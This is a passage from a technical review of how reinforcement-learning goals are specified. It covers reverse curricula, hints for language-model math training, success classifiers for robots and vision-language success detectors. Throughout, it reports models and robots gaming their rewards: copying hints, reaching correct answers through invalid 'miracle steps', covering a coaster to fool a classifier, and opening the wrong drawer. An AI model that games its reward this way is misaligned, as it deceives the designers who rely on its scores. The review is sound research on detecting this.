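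Learning was slower when the program expanded from all previous starts instead of only those of medium difficulty. Adding a reward for getting closer to the goal made little difference on the ring task and made performance on the key task considerably worse.

### What the method requires

The training program must be able to put the agent in any state, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a physical robot. The designer must supply at least one goal state, and random actions must be able to lead from it to every ordinary starting state and back.

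Irreversible events violate this last condition. Suppose the goal is an omelette. Random movements starting from an omelette never produce a whole egg, so the egg is already broken at the start of every practice run. The agent could do well in practice without learning to crack an egg, and only a test that starts with a whole egg would show this.

Random walks can also be inefficient. In *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019) tried them in small grid worlds. In one task, an agent that began a step from the goal and moved at random ended up back at the goal 34% of the time. The researchers instead took starting states from 1,000 solutions produced by a hand-written program, working backward from the end of each. This curriculum solved three tasks with locked doors that PPO could not solve alone. It needed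 more practice than PPO on five simpler tasks, and it didn't help in large worlds with long solutions.

Because training needs a seed, the designer can discover some impossible goals before it begins. A designer who wants a cup to stand between two boards can't supply a goal state if the cup is too tall to fit. Other impossible goals aren't caught this way because the goal state can exist but the agent can't reach it. For example, a simulator can place a ball inside a bottle whose neck is too narrow for it. Random walks from this seed produce only starts with the ball already inside. The agent's success rate is high from these starts, but the list never expands past the neck. The designer can see from this where the route is blocked, which a success rate of zero wouldn't show.

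### How the seed steers training

The seed doesn't change the reward. Florensa and colleagues note that a policy optimal for one set of starts is also optimal for any other set that covers the same states. The choice of seed therefore wouldn't matter with unlimited training. In practice training is limited, and the seed determines which routes the agent learns first.

A maze might be a corridor of 21 cells, numbered 0 to 20, with an exit at each end. Both exits are acceptable and pass the success test, but the seed is cell 0. The agent first practises from cells 1, 2 and 3 and learns to go left. By the time the starts reach cell 15, it has a reliable route to cell 0, so it probably walks 15 steps left instead of five steps right.

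Training does little to correct this. With Florensa and colleagues' discount factor of 0.998, the short route is worth 0.990 and the long one 0.970. The program also selects starts by success rate, not by route length. Once the agent succeeds in more than 90% of its attempts from cell 15, the program stops expanding from there. The agent might find the other exit by accident when it practises near cell 20, but most of its experience is of routes to cell 0. If someone later blocks the exit at cell 0, the agent may not be able to reach the other one.

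Now suppose that only cell 20 is acceptable. A wrong seed, a wrong test or both can produce quite different results:

| Seed | Exits the test accepts | Success in the first round | What the agent probably learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 20 | 20 only | High | Go to 20 |
| Cell 20 | Both | High | Go to 20, except perhaps from near 0 |
| Cell 0 | Both | High | Go to 0, except perhaps from near 20 |
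| Cell 0 | 0 only | High | Go to 0 |
| Cell 0 | 20 only | Zero | Nothing, because no start has a high enough success rate |

A good seed can partly compensate for a faulty test. If the test accepts both exits, a fully trained agent goes to whichever is nearer, as the formula for false goals predicts. With limited training and a seed at cell 20, the agent may never learn to use the false exit. The designer then gets the intended behaviour but doesn't find out that the test is wrong.

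If the seed is a false goal that the test accepts, the success rate is high from the first stage. Because the corridor is symmetrical, it also rises as it would with the correct seed. The mistake shows up in the success rate only if the test rejects the seed.

Florensa and colleagues' experiments could not have produced such a disagreement, because they defined the goal as a small region around the seed. For the two arm tasks, they also generated the test starts with long random walks from the seed, since choosing joint angles at random mostly gave impossible positions. In this setup, a wrong seed would affect the practice starts, the success test and the final evaluation.

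One advantage of a seed over a written test is that a designer can look at it. A picture of the seed state immediately shows whether the cup is lying on its side, which is not visible from a condition on the position of the cup's centre. Attempts in the first round are also short, so the designer can quickly watch a few and see how they end.

### When the list of starts becomes lopsided

Practice can concentrate in one region even when the seed and the test are both correct. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, trained a simulated arm to grasp a block on a table. Two runs differed only in their initial network settings, but the arm learned to succeed from different starting positions. Most of these positions lay in a narrow band beyond the block in one run and off to one side in the other.

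Chiu and colleagues attribute this to the critic, the network that estimates the value of each start. If the critic wrongly rates some easy starts as mastered, the program drops them and expands from the others. Later random walks begin in the remaining region, which gives the agent even more practice there. The list of starts may stay lopsided, and the policy then works only in familiar places, or the list may fill in very slowly.

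Their remedy is to train several agents in parallel, each with its own critic and list of starts, and to have random pairs swap critics every 20 rounds. Each agent then has to adapt to a critic that developed in a different region. They tested this on grasping, opening a door and inserting a key. With four agents, it beat the original method in most tests from medium and long distances, while results with two agents were mixed. The final policy is the best of the four, so some of the improvement may come from having four tries. They did not compare the method with the best of four separate runs without swapping.

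Swapping critics can't correct a wrong seed if all the agents share it. It also doesn't ensure that the agents practise around every acceptable end state. A designer who knows of several such states could put them all in the initial list, since the method only requires at least one.

### Sliding back through a worked solution

Language models also face sparse rewards when they solve long math problems. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes only about 1% of its attempts without a mistake. If it is given the first 19 steps correctly worked, it succeeds 80% of the time.

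Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea in a method called R3. Placing a language model partway through a solution is easy, because the program only has to include the earlier part in the prompt. For example, suppose that a teacher has 12 boxes of 6 pens, removes 9 pens and divides the rest equally among 7 classes. How many pens does each class get? The worked solution has three lines:

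- 12 × 6 = 72
- 72 − 9 = 63
- 63 ÷ 7 = 9

At first the model sees the question and the first two lines of the solution, and has to write the rest. Later it sees only the first line, and finally only the question. The reward depends only on the final answer. Real solutions are longer, and Xi and colleagues usually divided them into five or six stages.

Their main tests used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They trained it to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The table gives its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks.

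| Training | GSM8K | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 41.6% | 60.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.7% | 61.5% |
| Reverse curriculum in stages | 47.7% | 62.8% |
| R3, with all the stages mixed | 50.5% | 65.6% |

The staged version of R3 is closest to Florensa and colleagues' method, but it was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Its performance fell sharply whenever training moved to a new stage. The final version avoids these drops by mixing starts from every stage throughout training, so it no longer moves from easy starts to hard ones.

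The hardest starts contributed most to accuracy on GSM8K. Leaving them out reduced accuracy to 44.7%, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, while leaving out the easiest reduced it only to 48.9%. Xi and colleagues also gave a small reward of 0.2 for a wrong answer that was at least a number. Accuracy fell to 44.6% without this reward and to 45.4% when they raised it to 0.3. They suggested that the larger reward might lead the model to write any number instead of solving the problem.

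Xi and colleagues argue that R3 provides something close to feedback on each step without anyone grading the steps. If the model succeeds when it sees the first two lines but fails when it sees only one, it is probably getting the second line wrong. This inference works only when a bad step leads to a wrong answer.

The choice of worked solution affects what the model practices, much as the choice of seed does. A geometry problem might be solvable with either coordinates or similar triangles. Both solutions would earn the reward, but if the dataset contains only the coordinate solution, every partial start uses coordinates. A mistake in the worked solution would also carry over into the starts. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) found that models did much better when they continued from the beginning of a correct answer, and much worse when they continued from the beginning of an incorrect one.

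### Hints that shrink as the model improves

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, which adjusts the length of the hint separately for each problem. AdaBack reveals the first part of the solution and has the model finish it several times. If the average reward is below a threshold, AdaBack reveals more the next time the problem comes up. Otherwise it reveals less.

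They first tested AdaBack on an artificial task. The model receives 16 bits. For each one, it writes a bit of its own choice and then a check bit, which indicates whether the number of 1s among the input and chosen bits so far is odd. It earns the full reward only if every check bit is right. Any choice of bits is allowed, so each problem has 65,536 correct answers, but a random answer has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all the check bits right. Ordinary reinforcement learning never got beyond the small reward for using the right format. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 training steps, while R3 reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000.

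The differences were smaller on mathematics problems, where the reward depends on the final answer. Amani and colleagues compared the methods on a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters that had not first learned to imitate solutions:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH (harder) | DeepScaleR (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.9% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| R3 | 41.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
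| AdaBack | 39.2% | 9.1% | 9.0% |

AdaBack brought no benefit when a model could already solve nearly all the training problems, as with an instruction-trained Llama model on MATH, because hints help when successes are rare.

Later methods vary the length and content of the hint. *KnowRL* (2026) describes methods that reveal a fixed share of the solution, others that adjust the share to the problem's difficulty, and others that shorten the hint on a schedule. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) considers hints that range from an abstract cue to the answer itself. In *Teach to Learn* (2026), the model writes its own hints from a reference solution and earns a reward for hints that help it solve the problem.

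A hint can help a model answer correctly without teaching it to solve problems unaided. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore measures "hint reliance", or how much a correct attempt depends on the hint. If the model had a reasonable chance of writing the same solution without the hint, training on that solution is more likely to help once the hint is removed.

In one version of an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026), the hint in the prompt was a complete correct solution written by a smaller model. The model being trained, Mathstral-7B, learned to copy the answer. Before training, it scored 54% on a set of 500 problems. During training, its accuracy in tests without the solution peaked at 57% and then fell to about 36%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 71%. The copying was visible during training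 because the model's responses became much shorter and less varied.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In the pen problem, a model could ignore the boxes and the classes, answer 9 just because the teacher removed 9 pens, and get the full reward. If the designer wants a sound solution but the test checks only the final answer, every faulty solution that ends in 9 is a false goal.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured how often this happened in several models on 32 questions:

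| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates are probably higher than on typical questions, because Mang and colleagues chose questions on which a smaller model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but always by faulty reasoning. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The faults also vary in seriousness. Some solutions divide by x without checking that x isn't zero, while others contain a "miracle step", a sudden jump to the correct result with no valid derivation.

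Deng found a much higher rate, with wrong reasoning in 96.7% of 239 correct answers to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model was weak and the problems were hard, and the model also reached correct answers through wrong reasoning before reinforcement learning.

Luck explains some of the correct answers from Deng's trained model. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. On one problem, the model was right in 6 of 4,096 attempts, while random guessing would be right in about 4. The solution Deng prints for this problem reaches the right answer through a false claim about remainders.

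Lucky guesses also make it hard to interpret scores that count a problem as solved if any of many attempts is correct. With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would solve about 64% of AIME problems. Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on final answers alone. By this measure, it solved about 58% of the 2024 problems, but it found a solution with sound reasoning for only 26.7%.

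The model may sometimes recall an answer and then write steps that appear to lead to it, though the evidence is only a correlation. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems on which the model had made miracle steps, compared with 63% of those on which it had made other faults.

Training on final answers doesn't reliably fix the reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that the reasoning behind correct answers was worse on problems the model rarely solved at first. On problems the model failed to learn, the reasoning did not improve with training. This matters for reverse curricula because designers use hints mainly on hard problems. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy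 could rise even when the written reasoning had little effect on the answer.

None of these studies compares the rate of faulty reasoning with and without a reverse curriculum, so it is unclear whether starting near the answer raises or lowers that rate. A simple calculation suggests starting there could lower it at first. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each right 70% of the time, and an attempt with a mistake still reaches the right answer 2% of the time. When the model starts from the question, 2.8% of attempts have no mistakes and 1.9% reach the right answer despite a mistake, so 41% of the rewarded attempts are faulty. When only the last step is left, those figures are 70% and 0.6%, so less than 1% of the rewarded attempts are faulty.

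But the visible steps may also make the answer easier to guess. If faulty attempts now reach the right answer half the time, 18% of the rewarded attempts are faulty. The model might also learn to jump to the answer and keep doing so when it has to start from the question. Deng's copying experiment shows that a shortcut learned with a solution in view can harm performance when the solution is removed, although that model saw the whole solution instead of just the beginning. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without partial solutions, then checking the reasoning behind its correct answers to full questions.

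Designers can also change what the reward accepts. Mang and colleagues trained a second model to grade the whole solution against a list of requirements for each problem. Training with this reward raised the share of AIME problems for which the model found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%, and cut miracle steps by 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the requirements, scored the examples used to train the grader and judged the final results, so any systematic errors in its judgement could affect all three. Mang and colleagues found that its judgements largely agreed with those of human experts and showed no sign of favouring the new method.

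## Robots given pictures or examples of success

A simulator can report the exact position of every object, so a success test for a simulated robot may need only a few lines of code. A physical robot usually has only camera images, and recognising a well-placed cup in an image can require a vision system. Many designers therefore show the robot a picture of success, or a set of examples, instead of writing a test.

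### What a photograph leaves open

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard task for household robots. The robot must bring a room from its starting state to any of a set of acceptable goal states. It receives only a specification derived from that set, such as coordinates, a sentence, a list of conditions or an image.

Batra and colleagues point out that an image can fit many states, since an object not visible in the picture could be anywhere out of view. An image is also a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another. For example, a photograph of a closed cupboard looks the same whether the plates are in the cupboard or in a sink behind the camera. A robot that closes the door and leaves the plates in the sink would match the photograph without reaching the intended goal.

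A picture of the goal also contains details that don't matter to the task, such as shadows and the position of the robot's arm. If the reward depends on how closely the camera image matches the picture, these details can outweigh the object. Suppose a cup covers 2% of the image and the arm covers 15%. If the robot matches the arm's position but leaves the cup on the floor, out of view, about 2% of the image differs from the picture. If it places the cup correctly but parks the arm elsewhere, up to 30% differs, because the arm is missing from one place and appears in another. The robot therefore gets a higher reward for ignoring the cup.

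One remedy is to take several pictures from positions that show what a single view would hide. Another is to let the robot explore the room in its goal state and later ask it to restore that state. Batra and colleagues suggest also showing it rooms that are not in a goal state, so that it can learn which differences matter. A better representation of the image can't supply this information. For example, the dual goal representation of Park and colleagues removes camera noise but doesn't show whether the designer cares about the teapot.

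A single picture also can't show that several outcomes are acceptable. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, describe a bookshelf with more than one empty slot. A goal image shows the book in one slot, so the robot would always put it there, even when it started beside another. Their robot learned from examples of both placements and usually chose the nearest slot.

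### How a robot fools a learned test

A success classifier is a network that takes an image of a state s and estimates the probability p(e | s) that s is a success. It learns from pictures of successes and failures, and the robot's reward is computed from its output. One common reward is log p(e | s), which often rises gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal. Another option is to give a reward only when the output passes a threshold. *PAKT* (2026), which trains robots on four assembly tasks, uses a separate classifier for each task and gives a reward of 1 when the score exceeds 0.85.

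Success pictures are easy to collect because the designer can put a mug on a coaster and photograph it. Failures are harder to cover because a task can go wrong in many ways. A simple approach is to take the failure pictures from a robot moving at random. Suppose the coaster is visible in all of these but hidden by the mug in the success pictures. The network can then label every picture correctly by checking whether the coaster is hidden, so a robot that covers the coaster with its gripper gets the full reward.

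Testing the classifier on more random pictures might not reveal the problem. If it wrongly accepts one state in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random states has about a 90% chance of finding no error. But a robot that passes through 20,000 states in training would meet about two wrongly accepted states on average, and the reward would then train it to return to them. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier is safe only if its failure examples cover the whole range of possible states.

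*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) tested a fixed classifier of this kind in simulation. In one task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away. On average it finished 2.7 metres from the target, and with a different version of the reward it finished 3.9 metres away, farther than where it started. Training failed in both cases, but the distances don't show how much of the failure came from states that fooled the classifier.

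### Treating the robot's own states as failures

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps updating the classifier with what the robot does. After collecting success examples, it repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts under its current policy π, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The program trains a classifier D to tell the success examples from these records, labelling everything the robot did as a failure.
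3. It updates the policy with a reward computed from D.

The classifier and the reward have these forms:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / [ p(s, a) + π(a | s) ]

reward = log D(s, a) − log[ 1 − D(s, a) ]

Here p is a learned function that is high when the state and action resemble the success examples, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a. Since D/(1 − D) equals p/π, the reward simplifies to log p(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term rewards the robot for reaching states that look like success. The second rewards it for choosing less predictable actions, which keeps it exploring.

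A simplified classifier that takes only states as input shows why this helps. Suppose half of its training pictures are success examples and half come from the robot. If a kind of picture makes up a fraction *a* of the success examples and a fraction *b* of the robot's pictures, a fully trained classifier gives it a score of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

| State | Share of success examples (a) | Share of robot's states (b) | Score |
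|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper hides coaster, not yet tried | 0 | 0 | Undetermined |
| Gripper hides coaster, tried often | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mug on coaster, rarely achieved | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Mug on coaster, usually achieved | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Mug on coaster, handle turned in a way no example shows | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The training data don't cover the state in the first row, so a fixed classifier might give it any score. If the score is high, VICE corrects it once the robot starts exploiting it. The correction works only for false goals that look different from the success examples. If a mug on the coaster is cracked on the side facing away from the camera, its picture matches the examples, and VICE can't distinguish it from an intact mug.

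On three simulated tasks, VICE finished closer to the goal than the fixed classifier did. The table gives the average final distance over five runs.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Exact reward at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged crawling | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

VICE did better than the exact reward on two tasks, probably because its score guided the robot before it first succeeded. VICE needed many examples, from 500 for crawling to 10,000 for pushing.

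Examples of success also don't specify when the robot must succeed. Fu and colleagues derive different rewards for success that must hold at every step, at one particular step, or at least once. In a simulated running task, a robot trained to be at the target at least once came within 0.97 of it, while one trained to be there at every step came no closer than 2.01, though their average distances from the target were nearly the same.

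The "at least once" version has a weakness when the classifier is unsure. Its backup computes the chance of success from now on as

β(s) = p(e | s) + [ 1 − p(e | s) ] × expected β(s′)

This formula treats each step as a separate chance of success. Suppose a robot holds a mug beside the coaster, and the classifier gives that position a 5% probability of success. After 50 steps, the formula gives 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, although nothing in the scene has changed.

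### When real successes count as failures

The last two rows of the score table show the problem with labelling everything the robot does as a failure. As the robot improves, more of these labelled failures are actually successes, and the score for succeeding falls toward 0.5. If the robot finds an acceptable end state that no example shows, the classifier learns to reject it, so VICE can create missed goals even though it removes some false goals.

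*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in AGILE, a system that learns to follow instructions in a grid world of coloured blocks. A classifier scores an image against an instruction, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when the score is above 0.5. With this threshold, a skilled agent can lose its reward because it succeeds so often, and its performance then falls.

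Their remedy is to rank the agent's recent states by the classifier's score, discard those that look most like successes, and use only the rest as failures when training the classifier. Discarding 75% worked best. When the program discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

With the best setting, the agent followed 99.5% of instructions correctly, and the classifier's accuracy also peaked at 99.5%. The classifier's false-negative rate stayed below 3%, but its false-positive rate was between 20% and 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on the setting. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these early errors may have helped by giving the agent easier goals to start with.

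The remedy carries a risk, because a state that the classifier mistakes for success also gets a high score. If a gripper covering the coaster ranks among the top 75%, the program discards the example that would have corrected the error. Such errors were less likely in the grid world because the agent could see the whole grid. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that in a more realistic setting, the examples may come from a different viewpoint and the agent's own body may appear in the image.

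Their experiments also show how examples can settle an ambiguous instruction. A block in the top right corner may or may not count as "above" one in the bottom left. The researchers decided that "above" meant the square immediately above, and the classifier learned this meaning from the examples. In a harder task, the agent arranged blocks into shapes such as an L, in any position or orientation. This task had 390 million correct end states, and the classifier saw about one in 4,000 of them. By human judgement, the agent built the right shape in 92% of attempts with four blocks, but in only 24% when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

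### Asking a person about the most convincing states

A state with a high score could be a real success or a false goal, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. VICE labels such a state a failure, while AGILE leaves it out of the training data. Singh and colleagues had the robot show the state to a person and ask whether the task was complete.

At fixed intervals, the program picks the state with the highest score since the last question. Singh and colleagues first considered a standard method, asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, but it worked poorly. They wanted to stop the robot from exploiting false positives, and only a high-scoring state can be a false positive. Picking the highest-scoring state also takes fewer questions than picking states at random. If 1% of the robot's states are false goals, 25 questions about random states have a 22%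 chance of including one.

Tests of the method used a physical arm that learned from camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The designer supplied 80 pictures of success for each task. Training took about 90 minutes for pushing, four hours for draping and three hours for the book. Each success rate below comes from ten trials.

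| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Classifier with questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book on shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The robot asked about less than half a percent of its steps, so the improvement took little of the person's time. The two methods use the answers differently. Without VICE, the program adds both "yes" and "no" answers to the classifier's training data, so a "no" can teach the classifier to stop treating a wrong state as success. Asking questions without VICE solved the draping task, partly solved the pushing task and did not help with the book task.

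VICE already labels every state the robot visits as a failure, so the person's answer changes the training data only when it is "yes". The extra gain for the mug and the book therefore came from recognising real successes, which either restored missed goals or gave the classifier more examples. The best results came from combining automatic rejection of false goals with human confirmation of true ones. The success rates alone don't show how many false goals the person saw.

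Even so, this method can expose an error directly. It asks a person about the suspicious state, and the person can see the gripper covering the coaster, whereas VICE lowers the score of a false goal without alerting anyone. But the person can judge only what the camera shows, and would say "yes" to a picture of the closed cupboard even if the plates were in the sink.

The draping task shows why the picture matters. When Singh and colleagues instead trained a robot to minimise the distance between its gripper and the gripper's final position, the robot moved the gripper straight there and failed to drape the cloth over the box.

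Later systems applied learned classifiers to harder physical tasks. *REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, 2023) used VICE with 400 success pictures per task to teach a four-fingered hand to turn objects, and the hand succeeded about 80% of the time with one of them. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used classifier rewards to train an arm to route a cable and to move an object between bins. The arm succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, so robots trained this way don't always learn to exploit the classifier. Training began with 20 human demonstrations and took less than an hour per policy, which probably gave the arm little opportunity to find states that would fool the classifier.

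### Goals as distributions and as growing collections

Another way to use success examples is to measure how much they vary. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, describe a goal as a probability distribution over states, fitted to between 30 and 50 examples. In the simplest version, the distribution has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. The reward is

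r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

For one measurement x with standard deviation σ, this becomes −(x − μ)²/(2σ²). Suppose the standard deviation across the examples is 1 cm for the cup's position and 20 cm for the arm's. A 5 cm error then lowers the value by 12.5 for the cup but only 0.03 for the arm. The robot can therefore largely ignore the arm's position, even though nobody specified that it matters less.

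This mainly helps when irrelevant details cause the robot to miss its goal, but it can also resolve some ambiguities. If the cup and teapot appear in many places but the cup is always 10 cm to the right of the teapot, the covariance captures that relationship. The robot then learns to put the cup beside the teapot, wherever the teapot is.

The shape of the distribution can also create a false goal. Suppose a cup may go on a shelf at 50 cm or on one at 150 cm, and half of the examples show each. A single bell-shaped distribution has its mean at 100 cm, so holding the cup in mid-air earns the maximum reward of 0, while either shelf earns −0.5. Nasiriany and colleagues handle such cases with a mixture of four distributions, which can place a separate peak at each acceptable location. Any distribution also reflects how someone chose the examples. If every picture shows the lamp on, a lit lamp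 becomes part of the goal, and if some show the cup tilted, the robot learns to tolerate a tilt.

DisCo RL extends hindsight relabeling to these goals. It moves the mean to a state the robot reached and takes the covariance from another stored goal, so the attempt counts as reaching a goal where only certain details matter. In simulated tasks, it often did as well as training with the true reward and consistently did better than VICE. Nasiriany and colleagues note that VICE may have failed because it had only 30 to 50 examples, far fewer than in its original tests.

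*Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) uses a growing collection of accepted end states. The collection starts with the final states of human demonstrations. Whenever an attempt succeeds, the program adds its final state, and each new attempt aims for a state drawn from the collection. In the paper's hardest task, two simulated arms pick up two cables and plug a 3.5 mm audio jack into its socket. A distance test suits this task badly because a jack can be very close to the target position and still be outside the socket.

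The growing collection of goals helps with missed goals because the robot no longer has to reproduce one exact arrangement of arms and cables. A separate test of whether the jack is in the socket keeps near misses out of the collection. If that test wrongly reported success, the program would add false goals and later command the robot to reach them.

Davchev and colleagues also changed the relabeling. Ordinary hindsight relabeling uses states that the robot reached, which may have little to do with inserting a jack. Theirs uses states from the demonstrations. With 55 demonstrations, the success rates were:

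| Method | Jack insertion | Bringing the two cable tips together |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 16.1% | 88.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with demonstrations | 4.3% | 99.7% |
| The same, with ordinary relabeling (future rule) | 18.4% | 97.8% |
| The same, with goals from demonstrations | 78.9% | 98.8% |

The choice of relabeled goals made a large difference on the long task and almost none on the short one. With only ten demonstrations, the new method inserted the jack in 32% of attempts, while reinforcement learning with ordinary relabeling never did. This comparison tests the source of the relabeled goals, so it doesn't show how much the growing collection contributed.

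### General-purpose success detectors

Each classifier in these experiments learned to recognize success at a single task. Newer detectors use large vision-language models, which take a video and a written instruction and classify whether the robot carried it out. The designer no longer needs to collect examples for each task, but has to rely on a model trained mostly on other scenes.

Error rates vary widely with the test. *Guardian* (2025) recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones, so it accepted 24% of failures as successes. The 9% "false-positive rate" it reports is the share of successes it flagged as failures. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on a familiar type of robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so *RoboJev* accepted at most 9.6% of failures.

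Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. RoboJev's AUROC fell from 0.993 on the familiar robot to 0.890 on robots and laboratories it had not seen, slightly below the 0.900 that the same model scored before its specialised training. *TOPReward* (2026), which uses the probabilities a general model gives to its answers and needs no reward training, reached 0.965 on 279 attempts.

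A broader test, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), gave worse results. It evaluated 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, which means that its error rates on successes and failures averaged about 23%. Detectors were nearly perfect when an object's visible movement settled the outcome, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to predict success, the kind of error that creates false goals.

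Early in training, when a robot rarely succeeds, even a moderate false-positive rate can mean that most rewarded attempts are failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and a detector with Guardian's error rates supplies the reward. The detector would accept about 9 of the successes and 22 of the failures, so about 70% of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

False positives can also do more harm than false negatives after training. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added artificial errors to the detector that signals to a planning model when a robot has finished a command. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false negatives reduced performance moderately and false positives reduced it severely, probably because the planner moved on from unfinished commands. The comparison may understate the harm of false negatives. The artificial errors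 were independent, so the next check usually caught a missed success, but a real detector may keep missing it.

### A wrong drawer that looks like progress

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a robot trains against one of these detectors. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and one possible failure was opening the upper drawer instead. The main detector was Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. The training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which the correct progress score was zero.

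In simulation, training with Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training with the simulator's exact measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Policy | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
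|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on exact completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on a corrected Robometer score | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A designer could easily miss this error. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots using only rewards from a video-language model, measures true success separately and never gives the result to the robot. This check would expose a robot that only fools the detector. In the drawer task, however, true success also rises, so the designer would have to count each kind of failure to notice the problem.

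Robometer's overall AUROC on attempts by the initial policy was 0.850, but most of the failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance. Robometer also has a success test for ending attempts during training. In a related drawer experiment, this test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes.

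Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training that penalises large changes to the policy:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

The constant β controls how far the policy can move. Suppose that 17% of attempts open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% do neither, with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 0.25, the shares become 42%, 35% and 23%. Attempts that open the wrong drawer become more common as long as they score higher than the outcomes they replace, even if they score no higher than attempts that open the right one.

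The formula uses only attempts by the initial policy, so a designer can use it to look for likely errors before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task in which a robot had to stack a particular cube. They predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of that error from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

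They also corrected the reward without human labels. The program redraws each simulated attempt with the objects that the instruction doesn't name in their original positions, and Robometer scores the new video. Opening the upper drawer no longer looks like progress, because the drawer appears not to have moved. This nearly eliminated the extra wrong-drawer failures, but it also hides damage to objects the instruction doesn't name. If the robot opened the middle drawer and knocked over a vase, the redrawn video would show the vase still standing.

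## Tests with a goal made ambiguous or impossible on purpose

In most experiments, nobody knows whether the goal is wrong, so nobody can say whether training would have revealed the error. Some researchers therefore create the fault themselves. They know what the agent should have done, so they can check which measurements show the error.

### Targets that no agent can reach

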